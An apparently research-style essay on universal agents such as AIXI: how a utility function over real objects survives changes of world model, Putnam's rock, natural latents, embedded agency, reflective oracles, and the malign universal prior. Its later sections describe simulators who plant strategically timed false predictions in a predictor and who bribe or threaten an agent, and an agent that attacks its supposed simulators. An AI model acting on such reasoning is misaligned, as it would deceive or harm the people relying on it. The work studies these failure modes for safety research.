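The old end cells correspond to the new end cells, and the extra cell in the middle is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The old utility function gave 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others, so the new one gives 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to the others, as common sense suggests. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the agent would get 1 in new cell 2 and 0.503 in new cell 3, and it is less clear that anyone would want that.

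de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same actions and observations, and it is too slow for large ones. Even for the corridor, the search got stuck in several different local optima, and the table shows the best of ten runs. Soares describes the work as a preliminary examination of an open problem.

The method can also give a simulated object the same value as a real one. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, so if they have the same structure, it matches them state for state. Suppose the old model has a vault that is either empty or contains a diamond. In the new model, the vault is a computation whose memory is in one of two states, which respond to every action and produce every observation exactly as the old states did. The translation then matches the states perfectly and gives the simulated diamond the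 full value of the real one. An agent that discovered its vault had been computed all along would keep making diamonds in it. This would suit designers who want the agent's goal to survive a change in physics, but not those who want it to value only real diamonds.

### A rock that computes anything

The translation φ is a decoder that takes a model's state and returns a statement about objects. De Blanc constrains it by requiring the two models to agree in their predictions. Without a constraint like this, a decoder can find any object in almost any process.

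Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in 1988, using finite-state automata, which are simple machines that move between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Chalmers (1996) lays out the steps in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing a rock slightly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam labels the ranges of states it passes through in each of the seven minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. If A is defined as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock runs through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton.

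Chalmers replies that an implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't occur. If the system were in state A, it would have to move to B, however it had reached A. On a slightly warmer day, the rock would have been in states that aren't on Putnam's list, and his construction doesn't specify what would have happened then. An automaton may also have rules for states that it doesn't visit during those seven minutes, and the construction doesn't match those states to anything in the rock.

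But Chalmers shows that this stricter condition is easy to meet. Suppose the system contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Each combination of a clock reading and a dial setting is a separate state, and each dial setting can correspond to a different run of the automaton. With enough settings, every state of any automaton without inputs can be paired with some combination, and the system would make the right transitions even from states it never actually enters. His eventual remedy uses automata whose states have several components. According to *Causal Topology* (2019), he grants that the finite ones are no more powerful as computers than ordinary automata. However, implementing them requires more of a physical system, because it needs a separate part for each component.

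Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that even on Chalmers's account, one system can implement several automata at once.

A utility function can easily test counterfactuals in a world program by running the program on actions the agent never takes. A decoder that applies the label "stone" to whatever was in memory during one particular run will fail on the next run. But if the program records the agent's actions, a decoder could feed them into its own simulation of a vault and report on the simulated stone. Its reports would fit every possible sequence of actions, even though the world program supplied only the record.

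### Limits on the decoder

One response is to limit how much computation the decoder may do. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that by Putnam's logic a list of whole numbers would implement any computer, with the number *N* standing for step *N*. Such a mapping only lists the steps of a computation that somebody has to carry out elsewhere. The post proposes computational complexity as the test of a genuine mapping, so a genuine decoder should need much less computation than a simulation of whatever it reports on. Finding a stone in a list of atoms takes far less computation than simulating the atoms, but the decoder with its own vault does all of the computation itself and fails the test.

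Limiting the decoder's length is riskier. The laws of physics may be short, so a decoder that simulates a vault from scratch might take only 2,000 bits, while an honest decoder for a sprawling and unfamiliar program might need 50,000. A limit of 10,000 bits would exclude the honest decoder and admit the one that simulates the vault. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the similar concern that a strong simplicity requirement might rule out the direct translator, because it has to translate from a very large predictor. A time limit can also exclude honest decoders, for example if the program stores its world in a form that takes a long time to unpack.

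Some philosophers object that Putnam's states are unnatural. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states, and whether something has a mind should be objective. The designer of a utility function has more freedom, since a goal may rest on a convention. The designer could pick a programming language and a time limit and define diamond as whatever the shortest permitted decoder finds. The choice of language would then determine the borderline cases, much as the choice of universal computer determines the odds between a real vault and a computed one.

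### Diamonds on different levels

Even an honest decoder can find both real and simulated diamonds in a world model. Suppose the world program computes quantum fields and has no basic term for a diamond. A real diamond is then a pattern in those fields. So is a diamond in a vault simulated by a computer in that world, though the decoder has to interpret the computer's transistors and data format to find it.

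The next table compares three rules for counting diamonds. The computed stone is a partial simulation if the agent's instruments are ordinary, and a complete simulation if a machine also computes the instruments.

| What counts as diamond | Stone in a world of basic atoms | Stone in a quantum world | Computed stone, ordinary instruments | Computed stone and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only carbon that is basic in the program | Yes | No | No | No |
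| Any pattern with the structure of carbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon on the same level as the agent's instruments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The first rule, which AIXI-atomic uses, rejects every real diamond in a quantum world. The second accepts any detailed simulation. The third is the most useful, and a utility function could apply it by experiment. It could copy the world program, put a pane of glass from the agent's laboratory next to the stone in the copy, and run it. A scratch on the glass would show that the stone is real, because a computed stone can scratch only computed glass. The agent may have no way to do this experiment, but its utility function can, because the program is available to it as data.

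The function must first find the laboratory. It can start from the percepts, since every program outputs them, and could then trace the causes of the camera picture backwards. In an arbitrary program, "the cause of the picture" may have no clear meaning, so Arbital discusses restricting the hypotheses to a language in which causes are explicit. One example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that specifies how each variable depends on others at the previous step. Such a language can still be very general, but the best network may then be one that simulates some other kind of program, which would hide the diamonds again.

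If the vault and all its instruments are simulated, the chain of causes leads from the simulated camera back to the simulated stone, and then to the chips that run the simulation. The third rule stops at the stone and accepts it. A designer who wants to reject this stone but still accept real stones in a quantum world needs a rule that accepts quantum fields as a foundation for carbon but rejects chips as one.

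Coverage might distinguish real diamonds from simulated ones. A translation from fields to atoms works everywhere in a quantum world, whereas a translation from transistors to simulated atoms works only inside one machine, and only until somebody loads a different program. A utility function could require a translation that covers the whole world program. This would exclude the computed vault, because the world program also contains the machine's surroundings. But the designer would have to specify how much of a world the translation must cover. Carbon atoms don't exist inside a neutron star, so a rule that was too strict would reject every diamond.

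### Can anyone read the model?

These rules all assume that somebody can look inside a world model and understand what is there. Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, advises against counting on it. In the approach based on AIXI, an agent plans with a predictive model that it keeps learning and that is nearly a black box to its designers. He thinks this describes pretrained neural networks fairly accurately, because interpretability techniques capture only part of what goes on inside them. In his view, researchers may reasonably hope for access to a model's predictions, or for training methods that make an agent short-sighted or cautious about ambiguity. But he rules out "looking into an alien ontology and reading out a clean object" labelled "human values", along with many subtler versions of this mistake. He allows that his own approach may still assume too much access,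 because reinforcement learning trains behaviour without exposing any explicit planning.

If he is right, a designer can't rely on a utility function that identifies stones in the model's internal states, and has to give the agent its goal through its percepts. Researchers in an opposing programme hope to find conditions under which one model's concepts are guaranteed to appear in another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out most of the likely meanings before they heard it. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, and researchers have merged parts of separately trained ones.

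Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observable quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂. To explain these, each model uses a hidden variable of its own, called a latent. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The first condition, mediation, means that Λ accounts for everything the two observables have in common. The second, redundancy, means that either observable alone determines Λ. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so one can measure it from either. Once it is known, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

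Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share, which includes Alice's latent because either observable determines it. The converse also holds. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each observable alone determines it. Both results are robust to small errors in the conditions.

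For the vault, *X*₁ could be a detailed camera recording and *X*₂ a series of scale readings. If each reveals with near certainty whether there is a diamond, and they are otherwise unrelated, then "diamond in the vault" is approximately a natural latent, and any model that explains how the two agree must contain it in some form. But a natural latent doesn't always exist. And although the theorem shows that there is a translation, it doesn't provide one. Wyeth calls the strategy nice and says it addresses some of the core problems, but he isn't sure its goal is achievable even in principle.

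Redundancy also makes a natural latent a function of the observables. If these are the agent's percepts, the latent can't make the distinction that matters most here, between a real vault and a complete simulation of it. A history-based utility function has the same limitation. One could instead apply the theorem to quantities inside the models, such as the two halves of the stone. Alice and Bob would then have to agree in their predictions about the halves, but two world programs that agree about every percept may disagree about the halves or may not contain a stone.

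## When no hypothesis matches the real world

A utility function that could find a stone in any world program would still need the right program to read. Mennen's rule applies the function to every program that fits the agent's history, which is enough if one of those programs is the real world. A commenter on Heinisch's post about such utility functions doubted that one would be. The argument has five steps:

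1. If AIXI's formalism is literally true, the proposal works. The agent runs on a machine more powerful than any computer, the world runs on an ordinary one, and the utility function covers every computable world, including the real one.
2. It is more reasonable to assume that the world is at least as hard to compute as the agent. Then no hypothesis contains the world's true state.
3. The agent still predicts its percepts as well as any computable method, apart from a limited number of extra errors.
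4. But it applies its utility function only to approximations of the world, and the evidence has selected these for predicting percepts.
5. For an arbitrary utility function, there is no reason why a good approximation for predicting percepts should also be a good one for calculating utility.

The commenter conceded that one possible solution is to assume that similar worlds have similar utilities, but added that this would skip the hard part of the problem.

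### Better predictions, worse decisions

Suppose an agent can't see inside a sealed drawer but can push a diamond into it through a slot. Doing so loses the agent 0.3 units of utility, and it gains 1 unit if the drawer ends up containing a diamond. In the real world, which is not among the agent's hypotheses, the drawer is empty. Two of its models come close to the real world. In model A the drawer already contains a diamond, and in model B it is empty.

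The models also describe the noise in the agent's camera differently. Neither description is right, but A's is better by 0.001 bits per step, so at each step A gives the actual percept about 1.0007 times the probability that B does. This is roughly the advantage, per flip, of knowing that a coin is fair over believing that it lands heads 51.9% of the time. The odds therefore double in A's favor only every 1,000 steps. If A is 10 bits longer than B, the odds change as follows.

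| Steps | Odds of A to B | Probability that the drawer is empty | Gain from adding a diamond | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 99.9% | 0.70 | Add one |
| 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.20 | Add one |
| 11,000 | 2 to 1 | 33% | 0.03 | Add one |
| 12,000 | 4 to 1 | 20% | −0.10 | Leave it |
| 20,000 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | −0.30 | Leave it |

By step 20,000 the agent predicts what its camera will show better than it did at the start, but it is almost certain of something false about the drawer. Evidence unrelated to the diamond has shifted the odds a long way, whereas in the case of the real and the computed vault the odds never changed.

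A universal agent considers more models than the two in the example, including a version of A with the diamond deleted. This version predicts the camera noise exactly as well as A, so the odds between the two stay fixed. If the deletion takes 1 bit, the agent ends up giving an empty drawer a probability of about a third, and it adds a diamond. If the deletion takes 5 bits, the probability is about 3%, and it doesn't add one. So the noise can't make the agent certain that the drawer holds a diamond, but its final probability depends on how many bits it takes to edit a false model.

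### Which kind of smoothness would help

Let *d*(ν, μ) be the greatest difference between the probabilities that two worlds ν and μ give to the next percept, after any history. The assumption that would answer the objection is that worlds with similar predictions have similar utilities:

$$d(\nu,\mu)\le\varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; |U(\nu,a)-U(\mu,a)|\le\delta(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for all action sequences } a,$$

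where δ(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. If μ is the real world, an agent with an accurate predictor then also has a nearly correct estimate of utility, even though μ is missing from its hypotheses.

But two interaction-equivalent worlds make identical predictions, so *d* is zero and the condition forces their utilities to be equal. An agent that satisfies it can't prefer a real diamond to a complete simulation of one. The condition repairs the utility function by removing the preference that motivated a world-based function. The continuity conditions that Mennen, and Wyeth and Hutter, impose don't remove this preference, but they don't answer the objection either, because neither compares one world with another. Mennen's condition compares different action sequences within one program, and Wyeth and Hutter's compares histories that agree for a long time.

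One could instead measure how close a model is to the real world by comparing what the two contain. Under any sensible way of counting diamonds, a model with nearly the right diamonds in nearly the right places would then have nearly the right utility. But learning doesn't select for this kind of closeness.

The two kinds of closeness do go together when the agent can test for the object. Suppose the drawer stands on a scale that gives the wrong reading 2% of the time. Since the drawer is really empty, each weighing favours B by 5.4 bits on average, and A's better description of the noise takes about 5,400 steps to make up for that. An agent that weighs the drawer every 1,000 steps will therefore settle on B. So if the agent keeps testing, having no hypothesis that matches the real world does much less damage to a preference for real diamonds over partial simulations than to a preference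 about something the agent can't test.

### Why a physical agent faces this problem

AIXI is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses, which are all programs, can be a world that contains it. This isn't always a problem, because Hutter's world programs receive the agent's actions as input and don't have to calculate them. If a chip could somehow run AIXI in an otherwise ordinary room, and AIXI affected the room only through its actions, a program could still predict the percepts that follow from each action. No hypothesis matches the real world when percepts depend on something inside the agent other than its actions, such as the heat its processor gives off, or when the world contains a second AIXI.

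AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that use at most *t* steps of computation per cycle, but it needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle itself. With *l* = 100, that is about 10^30 times as many as any of its hypotheses may use, so none of them could simulate another agent like it.

In the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one participant argues that nobody can get a perfect model of the universe from inside it, and that expecting one is unreasonable. Solomonoff induction can still provide a computable approximation that is among the best available. This is a fair defence of the agent as a predictor, but it doesn't answer the fifth step of the objection, which assumes that the predictions are good.

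### Predicting actions along with percepts

One way to put the agent into its own world is to have it predict its actions as well as its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the most direct version of this idea, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to a single sequence of actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, it calculates what would probably follow if that action came next.

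This changes how the agent weighs hypotheses. After a history *h*, when it considers the action *a*, hypothesis ν_i gets the weight

$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)},$$

where ν_i(*ha*) is the probability that ν_i gives to the history followed by the action, and ξ_U is the universal mixture over whole sequences. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action. Suppose a real vault and a computed one are equally probable so far, but the first hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the agent will now make a diamond and the second gives 10%. When joint AIXI considers making one, it calculates as if the vault were 90% likely to be real, and when it considers doing anything else, as if it were 10% likely. For AIXI, its own actions are not evidence for either vault.

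Joint AIXI's own actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask how well it would predict if an adversary chose the actions. They start with a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the action before it. They show that for some action sequences, all of them incomputable, the joint mixture fails to learn the copying rule, and the probability it gives to the whole record of copies falls towards zero. By contrast, if the shortest copying program is 20 bits long, AIXI's usual mixture gives that record a probability of at least 2^−20, or about one in a million, however long the record gets.

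The universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, and a common remedy is to rescale them so that they add up to one. The agent then learns every deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, whatever actions the adversary chooses, in the sense that its probability for the actual next percept approaches one. Since rescaling fixes the copying example, the missing probability must have gone to the possibility that the sequence stops, not to a wrong copy.

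Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The negative result also doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose the actions that fool it. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a different mixture, which turns each hypothesis about whole sequences into an environment before combining them. This mixture updates its weights on percepts but not on actions. It assigns every percept record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's usual mixture assigns, so the copying environment can't defeat it.

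### Reflective oracles

A more thorough remedy enlarges the hypothesis class until it includes worlds with the agent in them. It relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle isn't enough, because an agent that uses one to predict all computable worlds is itself a machine with an oracle, so it is again harder to compute than anything it predicts.

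A reflective oracle also answers whether a machine outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, even if that machine consults the oracle. This would lead to a paradox if the oracle always had to give a definite answer, because a machine could query whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The definition therefore lets the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. In this example, the oracle answers yes half of the time, so the machine outputs 1 half of the time, which is consistent with the definition.

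Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used such an oracle to construct a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. Its hypotheses can therefore include a world that contains the agent itself. The agent then has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true world a positive prior probability.

Earlier impossibility results had shown that a class with a grain of truth can't combine certain properties. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a class of policies that contains every computable policy and all the relevant optimal ones, but is still limit-computable. The solution requires the agents' shared environment to be computable, but the environment doesn't have to be finite or follow the same pattern over time.

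Leike and Hutter showed that standard AIXI isn't limit-computable, so the reflective version is in one respect easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent and its environment together, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. If it is, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing because other agents are learning.

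### Does restoring the true world help?

Convergence of this kind concerns actions and percepts. Whether it also helps with the drawer depends on which competitors the true world has.

Suppose the agent's hypotheses also include the true world, *T*, which has an empty drawer and describes the camera noise correctly. If *T* predicts better than A by 0.01 bits per step but is 200 bits longer, its weight equals A's after 20,000 steps and is about 1,000 times A's after 21,000. No model can overtake *T* in the long run by predicting better, because no model predicts better than the truth. The agent therefore continues to apply its utility function to the true state of the world, with a weight that doesn't shrink toward zero. This improves on the first example, in which a false model won because it was good at something irrelevant.

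But the enlarged class also contains *T′*, which is the same as *T* except that the drawer holds a diamond. No percept distinguishes them. If *T′* is 2 bits longer than *T*, the agent is 80% confident that the drawer is empty and adds a diamond. If *T′* is 2 bits shorter, the agent is 80% confident that the drawer already holds a diamond and leaves it alone, even though its predictions are perfect and the true world is among its hypotheses.

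Predicting actions doesn't help to distinguish two worlds in which the same agent sees the same things, because the agent also does the same things in both. Its behaviour can favour one of two universes that agree about percepts only if they disagree about what it will do, as in the example of the 90% and the 10%. The hypotheses that describe the agent correctly in each world don't disagree about this, so their relative odds stay as the prior set them. Reflective oracles thus solve the problem of the real world missing from the hypotheses for percepts, and for any fact that percepts eventually reveal. For other facts, they leave the agent in the same position as an AIXI whose world is computable.

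### An agent that doubts its own influence

Restoring the true world to the agent's hypotheses can also cause trouble if the agent learns that physics already determines its actions. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably come to believe that its choices have no effect and would then behave erratically.

He imagines the agent in an indestructible box, with one wire for percepts and another for actions. A short program describes the universe, and it takes about 10,000 more bits to specify what travels over the two wires. Christiano first supposes that the agent can do perfect Solomonoff induction, and compares two models:

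- In Model 1, the agent's outputs go to the output wire, and everything else follows the laws of physics.
- In Model 2, the program ignores the agent's outputs. The whole universe follows the laws of physics, including the computer in the box, which puts the signals on the output wire.

Both models predict the percepts perfectly, because the computer in Model 2 calculates the same outputs that the agent chooses. An experiment can't distinguish them, since physics determines the experiment too. They differ only in what they predict for outputs that the computer doesn't produce. More generally, Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it doesn't take.

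Model 2 needs no extra code to connect the outputs to a wire. Christiano estimates that this makes it about 10,000 bits shorter than Model 1, so it gets nearly all the probability. But it gives every action the same value, so it can't affect the decision. Christiano argues that many strange models lie between the two in length, and these would influence the decision more than Model 1. In one of them, the universe ignores the agent's outputs unless the agent produces a particular string of 19 bits, which brings a large reward. The agent would try the string, get nothing, and go on to the next one.

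Defining the agent's utility function over real objects doesn't solve this problem. In Model 2, the agent's output doesn't affect whether the vault will contain a diamond, so an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to prefer one action over another, and neither does an agent that wants reward.

Christiano doesn't expect an imperfect agent to escape the problem just because it can't simulate a universe that contains itself. This limit might help because the agent can easily check that the signals on the wire match its outputs, as in Model 1, but can check only a few of the signals that Model 2 predicts. If Model 2 loses one hundredth of a bit for every unchecked signal, its lead of 10,000 bits is gone after a million signals. But a sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to the claim that physics produces all the signals, instead of treating each match as a new coincidence.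 The agent might also see its own hardware at work, or know that its outputs come from an algorithm.

Wyeth makes two replies in a comment on the post. The first is that AIXI's hypotheses don't have to predict the agent's actions, because Hutter's definition gives them the actions as input. A program can copy an action from its input, whereas a program that explains the action physically has to calculate it. Wyeth considers the copying explanation simpler as long as the agent sees its body do what it chose. He thinks the post's argument applies mainly to agents whose actions can be corrupted, or that predict their actions and percepts as one sequence.

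This reply works well for an agent with a limited, local model of the world, in which describing its own computer would take a lot of space. It also works for exact AIXI, since no program can compute what AIXI does, so Model 2 isn't among its hypotheses. It is weaker in the case Christiano describes, where the short program for the universe already produces the computer and Model 1 has to specify where the free input enters the physics. Another commenter notes that Model 2 also has to locate the input wire. This reduces the difference between the models, but even half of 10,000 bits would be decisive.

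Wyeth's second reply is that an agent with complete control of its actions would ignore the possibility that the environment computes them, because this possibility should cancel out of the expected utilities. Christiano had already granted this for Model 2, so the disagreement is about the strange models. Another commenter suggests that the strange models also cancel out, since for every model that rewards a string there is another that punishes it. Christiano thinks it "outlandishly unlikely" that everything would add up to normal behaviour.

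The program lengths support Christiano's argument. If a strange model needs 100 bits more than Model 2, it is 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1. For Model 1 to affect the agent's choice, the strange models for and against a string would have to balance to within about one part in 2^9,900, and a difference of a single bit between two of them would prevent that. So the second reply fails if the 10,000-bit gap is real, and Wyeth's case depends on the first reply, which disputes the gap.

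An agent that treats its actions as evidence can also avoid this problem, at least for Model 2. When it considers making a diamond, it ignores all universes in which its body does something else. In the remaining universes, the computer in the box sends the command and a diamond appears in the vault. The agent can then prefer making a diamond even if it is certain that physics determined the outcome long ago.

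## When the agent's own world might be a simulation

If a computer simulates everything the agent can reach, then the diamond in the vault is a pattern in that computer, just as the diamond on the screen is. Whoever writes the utility function has to decide whether the diamond in the vault still counts as real.

### Two readings of "real"

On the absolute reading, a diamond is real if it belongs to the basic level of the world, which no machine in a larger world simulates. On the relative reading, it is real if it is on the same level as the agent. Suppose a machine simulates a laboratory in which a robot runs a video game, and there are diamonds both in the game and in the laboratory's safe. None of these diamonds are real on the absolute reading. On the relative reading, the ones in the safe are real because they are on the robot's level, but the ones in the game are not.

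All of a universal agent's hypotheses are programs, so "basic" has to mean whatever a world program computes directly, without the help of a machine inside the program's world. Let *W′* be a program for a world with a vault, and *W* a program for a larger world in which somebody's machine runs *W′*. On the absolute reading, a diamond in the vault is worth 1 in *W′* and 0 in *W*. If nothing from the larger world ever enters the simulation, the two programs are interaction-equivalent, and only the prior determines their relative odds.

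In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Paul Christiano describes people who take the absolute reading seriously. In his scenario, a far-future humanity discovers that its physics is a Turing machine with perhaps 22 states. It takes this as a clue that it may exist only in the calculations of someone in a "more intrinsically meaningful/important universe", and spends a tiny fraction of its resources trying to influence that universe.

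### What a diamond-valuing agent would do

Suppose the agent gives a probability *p* to its world being basic. On the absolute reading, each diamond it makes is worth *p*. If nothing it can affect in the computed case matters to it, the agent acts as if its world were basic, as with the computed vault. On the relative reading, each diamond is worth 1 whether or not the world is basic, so *p* doesn't matter, and neither does the choice of universal computer that *p* depends on. This agent will still turn down a picture on a screen, but it no longer prefers a basic diamond to a complete simulation of one.

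The two agents behave differently if the simulators respond to what they do. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance it is in a simulation. It can either make 100 diamonds or spend the time doing something the simulators want. In return, they would make a million diamonds, either in their own world or in the simulation.

| Option | Value on the absolute reading | Value on the relative reading |
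|---|---|---|
| Make 100 diamonds | 99.9 | 100 |
| Obey, for a million diamonds in the simulators' world | 1,000 | 0 |
| Obey, for a million diamonds in the simulation | 0 | 1,000 |

The simulators can bribe either agent, but bribing the relative one probably takes fewer resources, because they can add diamonds to the simulation by changing the machine's memory, while making diamonds in their own world takes carbon and energy. Threatening to delete the diamonds in the vault also works only on the relative agent. But the absolute agent may attack its supposed simulators to get at basic carbon, like the diamond maximiser whose hypotheses include only classical atoms.

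A bounded utility function limits what simulators can offer. If no outcome is worth more than 10,000 diamonds, a 0.1% chance of the best outcome is worth at most 10 diamonds, so both agents make their 100 diamonds.

The relative reading also needs a rule for determining the agent's level. If the agent's level is wherever its program is running, the agent could have its program copied into a simulation where diamonds take no effort to make, and count them as real once it was there. A designer could prevent this by defining the agent's level as the level of its original instruments.

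### The length of a simulated world

Under the universal prior, the probability of a simulation depends on how many bits it takes to describe one. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, who had commented on an earlier post. On the planet Predictoria, somebody uses the universal prior to make predictions. Adversaria has the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, and its inhabitants have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria. The shortest programs for the original and for one of the simulations have lengths of about

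$$K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the planet}\mid\ldots)$$

$$K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation}\mid\ldots)$$

Here *P* stands for the laws, *I*_P and *I*_A are the two sets of starting conditions, and *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* from *y*. The pointer specifies where in the world the observations come from. The second program does not describe Adversaria's computers or its inhabitants' plans, because these develop from the starting conditions by themselves.

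If the corresponding terms are about equally long, each simulation has about as much weight as the original. Dai concludes that the trillion simulations together far outweigh the original.

Whether they do depends on how the pointers work. Suppose every location in either universe has a 70-bit address. A trillion simulations together then weigh about 2^40 times as much as the original, which is a 40-bit advantage. There are only 2^70 addresses, so the advantage could never exceed 70 bits, even if the simulators filled their whole universe with copies.

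Suppose a pointer to a simulation consists of 50 bits that identify the simulators' project, followed by a serial number. A single simulation doesn't need a serial number, so its pointer has 50 bits. With a trillion simulations, each pointer has 90 bits, and their joint weight is 2^40 × 2^−90 = 2^−50, the same as that of the single simulation. However many copies the project runs, their joint weight is 2^20 times that of the original, which has a 70-bit address. Wyeth also denies in a comment that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one.

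In general, the joint odds of all the simulations against the original are at most about

$$2^{\,K(\text{pointer to the planet}\mid\ldots)\;+\;K(I_P\mid P)\;-\;K(I_A\mid P)}.$$

If the laws differ too, the exponent also includes the difference in their lengths. The simulators can therefore outweigh the original only if describing their universe takes fewer bits than describing Predictoria's universe and finding the observer in it.

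### How simulators could exploit the prior

In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Christiano argued that some simulators would have the means and the motive to do this. Suppose somebody feeds a camera's recordings to a predictor based on the universal prior and uses its forecasts to make important decisions. The hypothesis that the recordings come from the real camera has to specify that camera among everything in the universe, which takes many bits.

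A rival hypothesis can start with a very simple universe. Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that if such a universe is hospitable, agents with preferences will appear in it and gradually extend their control. The hypothesis also needs an output channel, a rule for reading its predictions out of that universe. In the Game of Life, a simple grid world, the rule could read one particular cell at a fixed frequency. The inhabitants might guess that somebody is using their universe as a hypothesis, work out which output channels are simplest, and write predictions there. They would choose which predictors to imitate, so the program wouldn't have to specify the camera. They could then predict correctly until an important decision came up, and at that point make a false prediction that served their own goals.

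If only one civilisation in a thousand would try this, that adds about 10 bits to the length of the hypothesis. Christiano thought it plausible that such hypotheses have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior weight that remains after excluding programs that do nothing interesting. A billionth corresponds to only about 30 bits.

The limit on Solomonoff induction's total error doesn't rule this out. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that even if a hypothesis is nearly always right, its few errors can be strategically timed. For an agent that wants diamonds, one false prediction about which button fills the vault might be enough to make it press the wrong one.

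Wyeth used to think that this wasn't an attack, because if the universal prior gives simulators substantial weight, then so should everyone. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer. Under the prior, observations could just as well come from inside a star or from a dust cloud, so the hypothesis that the world is real needs extra bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to a robot or a brain. People wouldn't find that source surprising, because they know that anything that reasons about the universe is part of it. Simulators care only about decision-makers, so the simulation hypothesis doesn't need most of those extra bits.

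### The disputed premises

Wyeth now thinks the argument is not obviously flawed, but he guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" because the argument depends on so many conditions. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without a special instruction in the program. A program that already described intelligence could use that description to point directly to the decision-maker in Predictoria. Life must also evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. The inhabitants must want to influence other possible worlds and have a lot of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Predictoria must be computable, and somebody there must be able to reason about Adversaria.

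Wyeth also argues that the threat fades with time. A hypothesis about interference has to specify when the interference happens. Fewer than 2^20 moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, which is less than one in a trillion of the first 2^60 moments. An agent that keeps seeing nothing unusual should therefore learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, though Wyeth concedes that this could take many years. Dai had argued that the simulators can keep the simulation hypothesis from losing weight. After interfering with one simulation, they can stop running it and use the computer for a new copy that starts from the latest untouched state.

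Experience also counts more against promises than against threats. An agent that obeys and gets no reward has evidence against the simulators, but an agent that obeys never tests a threat that applies only to disobedience.

Cohen, whose post Christiano was replying to, disputes that the simulators could find the output channel. The Turing machine that runs their world can write its output on a tape that nothing in that world can read. In one of his examples, the machine has 80 output instructions with three options each. That gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the simulators could not reduce however intelligent they were. Christiano replies that none of these simple rules would read out a camera on Earth either. A rule that did would need many extra states, and he expects more rules of that complexity to read out something a civilisation could control, such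 as the most energetic events in its universe, than to read out a camera. The simulators could also write to many channels at once. This is a good reply if the honest hypothesis needs such a complicated rule, because the simulators only need more weight in the prior than that hypothesis has.

Another dispute is about computing power. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that simulators must be able to understand a prior well enough to control it with less computation than it takes to use it. One reply is that such gaps in computation are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

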